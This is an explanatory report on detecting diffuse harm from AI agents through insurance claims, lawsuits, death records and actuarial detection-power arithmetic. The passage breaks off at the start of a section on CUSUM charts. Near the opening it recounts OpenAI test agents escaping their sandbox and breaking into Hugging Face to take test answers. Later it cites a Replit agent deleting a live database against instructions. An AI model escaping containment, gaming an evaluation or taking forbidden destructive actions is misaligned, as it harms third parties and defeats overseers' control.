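# Using insurance claims and actuarial statistics to detect diffuse harm from deployed AI agents

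## What is diffuse harm, and why would a single incident report miss it?

Diffuse harm is spread over many people or firms, and each case looks ordinary or has other plausible causes. Epidemiologists and actuaries (the statisticians who price insurance) look for it in large sets of records, where a small rise in a common event can become visible. The same approach might work for AI agents, which are AI systems that follow instructions by planning and taking actions in the world, with little or no human review of each step.

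Some harm from agents is easy to see. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to take the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts how Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 and OpenAI explained it five days later. The breach had a date, a victim and an identifiable cause, so anyone who knew the facts could describe it in a one-page report.

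Suppose a firm replaces its bookkeeping clerk with an agent. The clerk got 10 invoices in every 1,000 wrong, and the agent gets 11 wrong. The extra mistake is a supplier paid twice or a late tax payment, both of which firms have always had. The owner fixes it and perhaps asks an insurer to cover the loss. If 100,000 firms made the same switch and each handled 5,000 invoices a year, the agents would add 500,000 errors a year, and each would look like an ordinary bookkeeping error.

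Three more terms describe what an analyst would need to find those errors. *Exposure* is the amount of use of, or contact with, an AI system during which harm could occur, which here means the number of invoices that agents handle. The *baseline* is the number of claims or deaths expected if the AI system had no effect, such as the number of claims the same firms would have made if they had kept their clerks. A *signal* is a statistical excess over the baseline that justifies investigation but does not prove a cause. For example, a jump in bookkeeping claims might come from the agents or from a confusing new tax form introduced the same year.

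### Why somebody has to suspect AI first

An incident report describes one event in which someone already suspects an AI system of causing harm. When harm is diffuse, people have little reason to suspect AI, so they are unlikely to file a report.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages that a case must pass through to enter a public incident database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The biases at these stages multiply. If half of the cases at each stage got through, about one in 64 would enter the database. The double payment would be far less likely to get there. It would almost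 always drop out at the second stage, because the owner sees a mistake in the books and has no particular reason to ask whether an AI agent made it.

Mengesha and colleagues expect incident databases to be good at capturing sudden, dramatic, English-language events that plainly involve AI, but bad at capturing slow and subtle ones. Their example of a case the databases would probably miss is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

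This difficulty predates AI. When users of the painkiller rofecoxib had heart attacks, their doctors could attribute each one to many causes other than the drug.

### Incident databases and the missing denominator

The AI Incident Database is one of the three public collections that matter most for AI agents. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors sort them into incidents. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database. More than four-fifths of the submissions came from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in stories they happen to read. The database's definition of an incident covers alleged harms "where an AI system is implicated", so a harm qualifies only if someone already suspects that an AI system was involved.

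The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to classify clusters of news articles. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident. That is about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, although Mengesha and colleagues think the two draw largely on the same news. Part of the gap arises because the monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that resurfaces a month later can be counted as a new incident. Because the total depends so much on the counting rule, it is a poor guide to how much harm there is.

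A better count would still not give a rate. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count mixes together three things, and one can write the mixture as a product:

reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that get reported

Only the middle term describes how dangerous the systems are. If reports double, use may have doubled, or journalists may have become twice as interested, and an analyst can't distinguish either from a real increase in danger using the count alone. Estimating the middle term requires the exposure, which is the denominator, and some idea of the reporting share, but nobody publishes either for most AI harms.

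Mengesha and colleagues compared reported cases with estimated totals for one kind of harm, US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm. After removing duplicates and general trend stories, they found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 in the OECD monitor. They then used OpenAI's published figures and outside estimates of usage to estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The two sets of numbers measure different things, since most of those conversations presumably led to no injury, and the estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Still, the databases would include only a very small share of whatever harm there was. They would also mislead about the trend, because the count of cases rose while, by the same estimates, use tripled and the risk per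 conversation fell by somewhat less than half.

The third collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), covers agents specifically. It draws on 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merges 602 candidates into 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record must have a source and a verbatim quotation. The registry also separates realized harm, which actually happened to somebody, from demonstrations that harm was possible. A generative AI system itself acted in 336 of the records, and 81 of those (24%) involved realized harm.

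Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the 24% share as evidence that agents cause harm in a quarter of cases. The share mostly reflects who publishes. Of the 487 records, 285 are research demonstrations or vulnerabilities that researchers or vendors disclosed, and only five of those 285 involved realized harm. Leaving out the ten largest publishers raises the share to 40%. Kumar and colleagues state that the registry has no deployment denominators and that none of its counts estimates incidence or prevalence. One record may represent a single victim or a malware campaign with thousands. The analysis also excludes financial losses because too few sources reported them, so the registry can't show how much the failures cost either.

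The registry holds 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them did real damage. These failures are its closest match to the bookkeeping errors, but the mechanisms that Kumar and colleagues list are easier to notice. They are destructive commands, posts that nobody ordered, and control failures in physical machines. In the best-known example, from July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything.

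### What the reporting laws leave out

Laws that require companies to report incidents could in principle work better than relying on volunteers and journalists. The laws passed so far focus on severe events, and several are not yet in force.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The definition quoted in DLA Piper (2025) covers incidents that lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption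 of critical infrastructure.

Diffuse harm fails nearly every part of this test. A double payment is not serious, bookkeeping is not among the Act's high-risk uses, and no provider could show a likely causal link from one firm's ledger. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* names early detection of risks as one aim of the duty. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents*, published by Tech Policy Press, objects that the draft guidance assumes single failures, each with one cause, and so misses effects that build up over many occurrences. The article is about interactions between AI systems, but its objection also applies to one system making the same small mistake in thousands of places.

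The duty to report incidents also does not bind anyone yet, according to the dates regulators give. In 2026 the European Union passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postponed the core rules for high-risk systems from August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates for incident reporting as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It still lists the guidance as a draft.

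A separate reporting duty covers the most capable general-purpose models (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The rules for such models have applied since August 2025 (European Parliament, *AI Act* timeline, 2025). OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act made that breach reportable but may not cover future ones.

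California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to a lawyers' summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws apply only to developers of frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that both define a "large" developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A firm that builds a bookkeeping agent on someone else's model would normally fall outside both laws.

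Both also use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", as does a newer Illinois law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of its four categories require actual harm, and one of those applies only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or damage exceeds a billion dollars. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. They doubt that even the Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies.

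According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a New York report has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. These items don't include how many people used the system or how often it ran, so even if every developer complied, nobody could calculate an incident rate from the reports alone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services gets the power to write the detailed rules, which may matter later because the department also supervises the state's insurers.

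Legislators are hard to fault for much of this. They wrote these laws with catastrophes in mind, and a duty to report every double payment would overwhelm the regulator. As a result, though, enforcing the laws better would not reveal diffuse harm.

### Records that people keep for other reasons

The alternative is to look at records that exist whether or not anyone suspects AI. Three kinds are candidates.

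Insurers keep records of **claims**, which are requests to pay for a loss under a policy. A typical record includes the policy, the date of the loss, the date the insurer heard about it, a code or short description of the cause, and the amounts paid and set aside. The firm that paid its supplier twice makes a claim because it wants its money back, which is a much more dependable reason to report a loss than a sense of public duty.

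**Death and health records** are spread across several organizations. A doctor, medical examiner or coroner certifies a death, and a government registry stores the date, the coded causes, and the person's age, sex and place of residence. Hospitals and clinics hold the medical notes. Health insurers hold the bills, which list dated diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. These records would not normally show which software a person had been using.

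Courts keep records of **lawsuits**. Each lawsuit opens with a complaint, which lists the parties, the alleged events, the legal basis and what the plaintiff wants. Lawsuits share the main weakness of incident reports, because nobody sues over a product they do not suspect. They still belong with the other two because a court can force a company to hand over internal documents, and many separate complaints about one product can show a pattern.

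Insurers usually count coverage in *policy-years*, where one policy-year is one policy in force for one year. *Claim frequency* is the number of claims per policy-year, and *claim severity* is the average cost of a claim. Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 small accounting firms against professional mistakes for a full year, which makes 2,000 policy-years (a firm that joined in July would add only half of one). The firms make 60 claims and the insurer pays out $2.4 million. Frequency is 60 / 2,000 = 0.03, or three claims per 100 policy-years, and severity is $2.4 million / 60 = $40,000. Multiplying the two gives $1,200 per policy-year, which the insurer must collect from each firm to cover its losses, before expenses and profit.

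Unlike the incident databases, an insurer has a denominator for its claims because it knows how many policies it sold. But a policy-year measures insurance cover, and the insurer still needs a measure of AI use, which is the denominator that matters most.

Suppose that the next year all 2,000 firms hand their routine work to agents and make 66 claims averaging $36,000. Frequency has risen 10% and severity has fallen 10%. The insurer pays $2.376 million, slightly less than before, so anyone watching only the total would conclude that nothing had changed. A claims handler reading the files would find 66 ordinary mistakes. The only sign of harm is the rise in frequency, and it is weak evidence because a count that averages 60 often varies by about eight in either direction by chance.

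## Which harms leave a trace in claims, lawsuits or death records?

The 66 claims in the accounting example include only the agents' mistakes that somebody found, thought worth the trouble and took to an insurer. Most mistakes never become claims.

### From a harm to a usable record

Suppose an accounting firm's AI agent overlooks a deduction on a client's tax return, and the client overpays by $900. Seven things have to happen before an analyst could find that loss in pooled insurance data and connect it with AI.

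Before making a claim, the client has to notice the error, which may be harder with agents than with most software. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong output instead of crashing. A client who notices the error then has to blame the accountant, but doesn't have to suspect AI. Many clients would blame themselves or the tax office instead.

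The loss also has to be worth pursuing, and few people would argue for months over $900. Even if the client complains, the firm might refund the money instead of filing a claim. If its policy has a $5,000 deductible (the part of each loss that the policyholder pays), it has little reason to involve the insurer. Some firms don't report larger losses either, because they expect a claim to raise next year's premium.

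The policy then has to cover the loss. Some insurers now exclude AI, and many losses are uninsured anyway. Cyber insurance is probably the nearest comparison. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that it covers only 1% to 10% of cyber losses in the economy. Even businesses that have it recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach.

Next, a claims handler has to choose a cause code. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with insurers' public statements about 26 products and exclusions. It notes that the same AI loss can look like a cyber incident, a technology error, a professional mistake or a crime. For example, an invented legal citation looks like professional negligence, and a faked video of an executive looks like fraud. The code for the tax return would probably describe a filing error and leave out the agent.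 Finally, the insurer has to pool its records with other insurers', since one company may hold too few such claims to show a pattern.

The shares in this table are invented, but they show how quickly the losses multiply.

| Step | Share that gets through | Left of 10,000 harms |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | 50% | 5,000 |
| They blame someone | 40% | 2,000 |
| The loss is worth pursuing | 25% | 500 |
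| Somebody makes a claim | 60% | 300 |
| A policy covers it | 70% | 210 |
| The cause code mentions AI | 20% | 42 |
| The insurer pools the record | 50% | 21 |

An analyst who searched the pooled data for AI would find 21 of the 10,000 harms. Counting every accounting claim, regardless of cause code, would capture 105, because the pooled data contains half of the 210 covered claims. Those 105 would be mixed in with claims that had nothing to do with agents.

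These losses would matter less if the shares never changed, because 10% more harm would still produce 10% more claims. But replacing clerks with agents could easily change the shares. If people noticed 40% of the agents' mistakes, compared with 50% of the clerks', harm could rise by a quarter without increasing the number of claims.

### How many injured patients make a claim

In the table, 300 of 10,000 harms, or 3%, get through the first four steps. Nobody seems to have measured that share for AI agents, but researchers who measured it for medical negligence found slightly lower figures.

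The Harvard Medical Practice Study took a random sample of 31,429 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. Reviewers read 30,195 medical records and found 1,133 patients with disabling injuries caused by medical treatment (*The nature of adverse events in hospitalized patients*, 1991). Localio et al. (1991) then matched the records with statewide data on malpractice claims. Of 280 patients whose injuries the reviewers attributed to negligence, eight had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, the researchers estimated that 1.53% of such patients had filed a claim (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%).

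The same study shows that comparing total claims with total injuries can overstate how many injured patients claimed. Localio and colleagues estimated that New York had 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 malpractice claims, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. The share of injured patients who claimed was far below the roughly 13% this ratio suggests, because for most of the claims in the sample, reviewers found no negligent injury in the patient's records.

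New York was unusually litigious in the 1980s, so *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) repeated the study in two less litigious states. Nurses and doctors reviewed 14,700 hospital records from 1992 and found 161 negligent injuries. The researchers obtained claims data from the main malpractice insurers, which wrote roughly 80% of policies in Utah and 90% in Colorado. Only four of the 161 patients (about 2.5%) had claimed. The estimate was 3.8% for injuries that caused significant or major disability. Doctors in these states faced about half as many claims a year as doctors in New York, yet about the same share of negligent injuries led to a claim.

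Both estimates depend on very few claims and on reviewers' judgments about negligence. Still, both confidence intervals are entirely below 5%, so it's very likely that nearly all of these patients never made a claim.

Studdert and colleagues also compared the 109 negligently injured Colorado patients who did not claim with 256 people who did claim over care from the same year. The non-claimants were 60 years old on average, and the claimants 41. The odds of not claiming were 6.3 times as high for people with a minor disability as for those with a major one, and seven times as high for people aged 75 or older as for those aged 18 to 44. Studdert and colleagues suspect that the way lawyers are paid explains part of this. A lawyer who takes a share of the award has little reason to accept a retired client with a small injury, because lost income makes up much of a typical award.

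This makes it harder to use liability claims to detect diffuse harm, because each case tends to be small. It also means an agent that gave bad advice to pensioners would probably generate fewer claims than one that did the same damage to people with salaries.

Claims still carry some information about negligence. *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* compares them to a screening test for a rare disease, in which most positive results are false even though the test works. On average, a patient with a negligent injury is more than 20 times as likely to claim as a patient without one. In the Utah and Colorado figures, such patients were about 26 times as likely to claim, with claims from 4 of 161 negligently injured patients and 14 of the other 14,539.

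The second group is so large that an insurer could easily have missed a doubling of the harm. If negligent injuries in that sample had doubled to 322 and patients had kept claiming at the same rates, the number of claims would have risen from 18 to about 22. A count of 18 varies by about four through chance alone.

Claims over AI agents may not follow the same pattern. These patients had injuries serious enough to prolong a hospital stay or leave them disabled at discharge, so people with smaller losses might claim even less often. But a business with an accountant and an insurance broker is probably better at claiming than an elderly patient.

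### Which record each kind of harm would enter

The steps needed for a harm to be recorded depend on the type of record. A death registry, for example, records a death whether or not anyone is blamed for it. The table sorts the main kinds of AI harm by the records they could appear in.

| Harm | Records it could enter | Where most cases would drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury | Health insurers' bills, medical notes and death records; sometimes a liability claim or lawsuit | The codes describe the injury or disease and omit the software |
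| Financial loss to a client | A claim on the deploying firm's professional liability policy; a lawsuit | The client doesn't notice, or the sum is too small |
| Loss to the deploying firm | A claim on the firm's own cyber, crime or property policy | The loss is below the deductible, or no policy covers it |
| Discrimination | A claim on an employment practices policy; a lawsuit | The victim cannot see how the system treated others |
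| Dependence or lost skills | Usually none; medical records if the person seeks treatment | Nobody can date the loss or put a price on it |
| Damage to public debate | None, unless it includes a false statement about a named person, who may sue | No individual has a loss to claim for |

Bodily injury leaves the most complete trace in these records, but they rarely show what caused the injury. *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Medical Malpractice Claims* (Lee, Guthrie and Girvan, 2021), a report for the Society of Actuaries, notes that human and system errors generally have no code in the International Classification of Diseases, the standard list for coding causes of death. If an AI system misses a tumour on a scan and the patient dies two years later, the death certificate will list cancer. An analyst could find such deaths only as an excess over the expected number.

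The law offers a remedy for discrimination, but victims rarely know they have been discriminated against. A rejected job applicant sees only their own rejection, which looks like any other. The pattern is visible only in the employer's or software vendor's data, which outsiders seldom see unless a court orders its release.

Lost skills and damage to public debate normally leave no trace in claims, lawsuits or death records. Studdert, Brennan and Thomas observe in *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2000) that injury law is easy to study statistically because its cases usually involve "discrete, identifiable events". Junior accountants who let an agent do every reconciliation may never learn to do one themselves, but that loss doesn't happen on a particular day. If one of them misses an expensive error years later, the claim file will describe the error, but probably nobody will connect it with how the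 accountant trained. If agents fill online forums with plausible rubbish, everyone who reads them becomes a little less well informed, but nobody has a specific financial loss to claim for.

### Harm that nobody can sue over

Trout and colleagues, who include insurers, AI researchers and lawyers, complain that public incident databases include "diffuse societal harms that are not insurable because not litigable", which are of no interest to insurers. This objection would rule out much more than the last two rows.

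They make the remark in passing, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Liability insurance pays when the policyholder legally owes somebody compensation. Lee and colleagues explain that to win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury that led to compensable damages. Other negligence cases require much the same. A reader of a polluted forum would struggle to prove any of these things. Without a realistic lawsuit, the policyholder owes nothing, so the insurer has no loss to pay and no claim to record.

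*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues more broadly that insurance works well for individual healthcare, but that collective, systemic and slow-moving risks such as climate change exceed what insurers can absorb. This mainly concerns whether insurers can afford to pay. An insurer may record storm claims for decades before it decides that a stretch of coast is too expensive to cover, and the records stop only when it withdraws. Claims records of AI harm could be lost in the same way if insurers stop covering AI.

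The objection is right about liability insurance, but other kinds of insurance pay even when nobody is at fault. A life insurer pays when the insured person dies, with a few exceptions such as suicide soon after the policy began. A health insurer pays for treatment, and the hospital usually bills the insurer directly, so the patient doesn't have to decide to claim. *First-party* policies cover the policyholder's own losses, such as data that its own agent deleted. Trout and colleagues distinguish first-party losses from legal liability and want insurers to cover both.

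In the worked example, removing the need to prove fault would raise covered claims from 210 to 525. More importantly, it would include harms for which nobody could prove fault. If chatbots' health advice led slightly more people to delay treatment, patients might have no case against the developer, but health insurers would still pay for the more expensive treatment that followed.

The reply works only where somebody suffers a loss that a policy covers, so Trout and colleagues are right about lost skills and harm to public debate. But harm can be diffuse without being "societal" in their sense. Each of the bookkeeping errors, for example, costs a particular firm a particular sum, even if the firm could never prove who was responsible.

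### Jobs that employers never filled

Hiring is a harder case because individuals could suffer large financial harm without knowing it.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American labour-market research groups. The report estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. It states, "The missing workers aren't being laid off. They're not being hired in the first ..." Its researchers name AI as a possible cause but caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

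The figure of 1.5 million is the gap between a trend line and actual employment, so nobody could list the people. A different trend gives a different number. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon extrapolated from 2015 to 2019 growth, apparently for a somewhat broader group of jobs, and estimated a shortfall twice as large.

Unemployment insurance is a public programme that pays without anyone having to sue, and the states keep records of every claim. But it insures people against losing a job, so those records are a poor place to find new graduates whom nobody hires.

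A graduate with no recent wages would not qualify for unemployment benefits in Maine or Nebraska. Maine requires a claimant to have earned at least $7,494.72 during a base period of four earlier quarters. The Nebraska Department of Labor's *Who is Eligible for Unemployment Benefits?* gives a lower threshold, $5,297 for 2025, but the wages must come from employers that pay unemployment tax, and the claimant must be out of work through no fault of their own. A graduate who had a part-time job might pass the earnings test, but leaving that job to graduate would normally count as quitting. NELP, a workers' rights organisation, states in *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Monetary Eligibility Definitions* that the overwhelming majority of jobless workers receive no benefits.

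Some of the harm would still show up in unemployment claims. A worker who loses a job for a reason unrelated to AI can claim, and if AI has made the next job harder to find, that worker will draw benefits for longer. An analyst would need to look at how long claims last as well as how many people file them. This trace ends when the benefits run out, usually after six months or less.

Employment and earnings data are more informative. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) measured each college major's exposure to AI by the tasks in the occupations its graduates usually enter. They followed graduates' employment and pay around ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The Census Bureau's summary of the paper reports that among the most exposed graduates, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

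The earnings figures come largely from the quarterly wage reports that employers file for unemployment insurance. The unemployment system therefore holds evidence about graduates whom nobody hired, because a missing salary shows up in these reports even if no one files a claim.

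## How large must a harm be before aggregate statistics can show it?

In the accounting example, chance could easily explain the rise from 60 claims to 66. A short calculation shows roughly how many claims an insurer needs to distinguish a real rise from chance.

Suppose an insurer covers small firms against bookkeeping losses, and 5% of those firms use a bookkeeping agent. Firms without the agent make 2 claims per 100 policy-years, and firms with it make 2.4. The *relative risk*, which is the rate of harm among the exposed divided by the rate among comparable unexposed firms, is 1.2. Users would care a great deal about a 20% rise in costly mistakes, but their insurer would struggle to detect it.

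### How dilution hides the effect

Call the share of firms that use the agent p, and write the relative risk as 1 + d, so that p = 0.05 and d = 0.2. If the insurer's whole set of policies (its *book*) would produce m claims without the agent, then users account for pm of them. The agent multiplies only that part:

total claims = (1 − p)m + p(1 + d)m = m(1 + pd)

The total rises by the fraction pd, here 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1%. Counting exposed and unexposed cases together shrinks the visible effect, which is called *dilution*. In a book of 100,000 policies, the agent would raise the number of claims from 2,000 to 2,020.

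If claims are rare and independent of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the average. For an average of 2,000 claims, the standard deviation is about 45, so an extra 20 claims would not stand out from chance variation.

The analyst has to decide how large a deviation counts as an alarm. The conventional two-sided 5% test raises one when the count is more than 1.96 standard deviations from the baseline in either direction, which happens by chance one time in 20. *Detection power* is the probability that a test raises an alarm when a harm of a given size is real. If the harm moved the average count exactly onto the alarm line, power would be only 50%, because half of all counts would still fall short. For 80% power, the average has to sit another 0.84 standard deviations above the line.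 The excess, mpd, must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations:

mpd ≥ 2.8√m, so m ≥ 7.84 / (pd)²

With pd = 0.01, the insurer needs 78,400 expected claims, or 3.92 million policy-years at 2 claims per 100 policy-years. The number of claims needed is proportional to 1/(pd)², so halving either the share of users or the effect on each user quadruples it.

### What a usage flag is worth

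Now suppose each policy record includes a flag for whether the firm uses the agent. The analyst can count users' claims separately, and that count rises by 20% instead of 1%. The share p drops out of the formula:

expected claims among users ≥ 7.84 / d² = 7.84 / 0.04 = 196

At the baseline rate, the agent's users would file 196 claims in 9,800 policy-years. Since users are 5% of policyholders, the insurer needs 196,000 policy-years in total, a twentieth of what it would need without a flag showing which policyholders use the agent. The flag always reduces the data needed by a factor of 1/p, where p is the share of policyholders who use the agent, so it helps most while the agent is uncommon.

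| Share of firms using the agent | Rise in all claims | Policy-years needed without a flag | Policy-years needed with a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| 50% | 10% | 39,200 | 19,600 |
| 20% | 4% | 245,000 | 49,000 |
| 5% | 1% | 3.92 million | 196,000 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 98 million | 980,000 |

Insurers usually can't choose the size of their book, so it may be more useful to solve the formula for the smallest rise in claims they could detect with a given book. With 100,000 policies, 2,000 expected claims and no flag, the smallest rise in total claims that an insurer would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 / √2,000, or about 6.3%. If 5% of firms use the agent, it would have to raise their claim frequency by 125%, from 2% to 4.5%, to produce that rise. With a flag, a 28% rise among those firms would be enough. The accounting insurer's clients all switched to agents, so non-users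 didn't dilute the effect, but detecting a 10% rise would still require 784 expected claims, which would take about 13 years at 60 a year.

These figures are slightly optimistic because the formula leaves out the extra variation that comes with a higher average count. Correcting for that lowers the power with 196 expected claims from 80% to about 78%. The assumption that the insurer knows the baseline exactly matters more. If the insurer has no flag and estimates the baseline from one earlier year of the same size, the random error in that year's count doubles the requirement to 156,800 claims in each year.

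If policies carry a flag for AI use, the insurer can estimate the baseline from non-users. When non-users make up 95% of the book, this raises the number of expected claims required among users only from 196 to 206. The requirement rises to 3,920 once 95% of firms use the agent, because so few non-users are left for comparison. An insurer that starts recording AI use late may already be in this position.

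### The actuarial standard of 1,082 claims

Actuaries have a rule for deciding whether a group has enough claims to rely on its own data. The most common version gives a group "full credibility" if there is a 90% probability that its observed rate is within 5% of the true one. *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions* (Atkinson, 2019) derives the number of claims this requires. If a Poisson count has an average of m claims, its standard deviation is √m, and about 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645√m of the average. Setting 1.645√m equal to 0.05m gives m = (1.645 / 0.05)², or 1,082 claims. The US tax authority uses the same number of deaths to decide when a pension plan can rely fully on its own mortality data.

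The full-credibility standard has the same form as the detection formula, a constant divided by the square of a percentage, but it is a much weaker requirement. With the standard's 1,082 expected claims, an analyst would have 80% power to detect a rise of 8.5% but only 38% power to detect a rise of 5%. The bookkeeping insurer without a flag needs 72 times that many claims.

If a group has fewer than 1,082 claims, its own claim rate gets a partial weight, Z, equal to the square root of the ratio of observed claims to 1,082. A prior rate, such as last year's or the industry average, gets 1 − Z. In 9,800 policy-years, users of the bookkeeping agent would make about 235 claims, so Z would be 0.47. An actuary who observed their 2.4% frequency and had a prior rate of 2% would estimate about 2.19%.

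Credibility weighting is sensible for pricing because it helps keep premiums from jumping every year by chance. But an analyst who looked for harm in credibility-weighted rates would see less than half of the rise, so detecting harm requires the raw counts.

### Clusters and drift

The Poisson model requires claims to be independent, and they often aren't. If every bookkeeping error led to claims from three clients at once, the variance of the count would be three times its average, and the insurer would need three times as many claims to detect the same percentage rise. Statisticians call this extra variation *overdispersion*. The credibility standard rises in the same proportion, because the general formula in OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* uses the count's actual standard deviation rather than a Poisson one. Claims may cluster more with AI agents than they did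 with clerks, since one faulty software update could cause the same mistake at hundreds of firms in the same week.

Unmeasured differences between groups have a similar effect. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a study of death rates among the patients of English family doctors. Even after adjustment for patients' ages, the rates differed more than 30-fold between doctors, so the researchers widened the expected range. Otherwise, many blameless doctors would have looked dangerous.

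Extra claims can overcome both of these problems, but they can't overcome drift. Claim frequency changes from year to year because of the economy, new tax rules and the way handlers code claims. Suppose that these changes typically move it by 3% in ways that nobody can predict. The relative noise in a year's count is then

√(1/m + 0.03²)

The 1/m term shrinks as the book grows, but the 3% yearly drift does not. Even an insurer with every policy in the country would have 80% power only for a rise of at least about 8.4% (2.8 × 3%), so it could not reliably detect the agent's 1% effect. Detecting that effect with the same power would take about 71 years of data, if each year's drift were independent of the last.

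Ignoring the drift would be worse. An analyst with 78,400 expected claims who used the Poisson formula would raise an alarm at any change above 0.7%. Drift of 3% would then cause a false alarm in about four years out of five.

A usage flag removes much of this problem, which may matter even more than the twentyfold reduction. If a confusing tax form raises claims by 3% at all firms, the ratio between users' and non-users' claims stays the same. *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) compared adverse event rates in vaccinated adolescents with historical rates and with rates in unvaccinated adolescents from the same period. Using historical rates allowed earlier detection of rare problems but was vulnerable to changes in disease, diagnosis and coding. Using unvaccinated adolescents was much less vulnerable to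 these changes, but suitable ones were in short supply.

Drift can even reverse a result. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes an early test of the same American monitoring system in which an older whooping cough vaccine looked less likely to cause seizures than its replacement, although trials had found the opposite. The researchers traced this to strong trends in recorded seizure rates, which probably arose because health plans had become better at collecting the data.

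Comparing users with non-users doesn't remove every bias, because firms that adopt agents may differ from those that don't. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, simulated a harmless exposure that was slightly more common among people already at higher risk. As they added data, the margin of error narrowed around a relative risk above 1, falsely indicating harm. Adding more insurance claims can likewise make an estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

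### Why costs are noisier than counts

Insurers care most about money, so they might prefer to watch total payments instead of the number of claims. But a few very large claims can dominate the total. Suppose that nine claims out of ten cost $10,000 and the tenth costs $310,000. The average is $40,000, as in the accounting example, and the standard deviation is $90,000. To detect the same percentage rise in total cost as in the count, an analyst needs more claims by a factor of

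1 + (standard deviation / average)² = 1 + 2.25² ≈ 6

The 196 expected claims among users become about 1,190. Real liability claims can be more uneven than this.

Atkinson gives a milder example from life insurance, with 273 deaths under policies of four sizes, from $50,000 to $500,000. For full credibility, the insurer would need almost four times as many deaths when measuring by the number of claims, and just over seven times as many when measuring by dollar amount. A life policy has a fixed maximum payment, whereas the cost of a lawsuit is hard to predict.

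Diffuse harm by definition consists mostly of ordinary cases, so claim counts are better than total claim costs for detecting it. But counts would not reveal the harm from an agent that made the same number of mistakes but made each one more expensive. Capping each claim at, say, $50,000 before adding them up would be a reasonable compromise.

### Looking every month

An insurer would not want to wait for a full year's data before testing it, but every extra test increases the risk of a false alarm. If an analyst tests a growing count ten times, at equal intervals and at the 5% level each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Several statistical methods correct for repeated testing.

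One of them is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954 and which factories used for quality control long before hospitals did. The version in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* works as follows for the bookkeeping agent's users:

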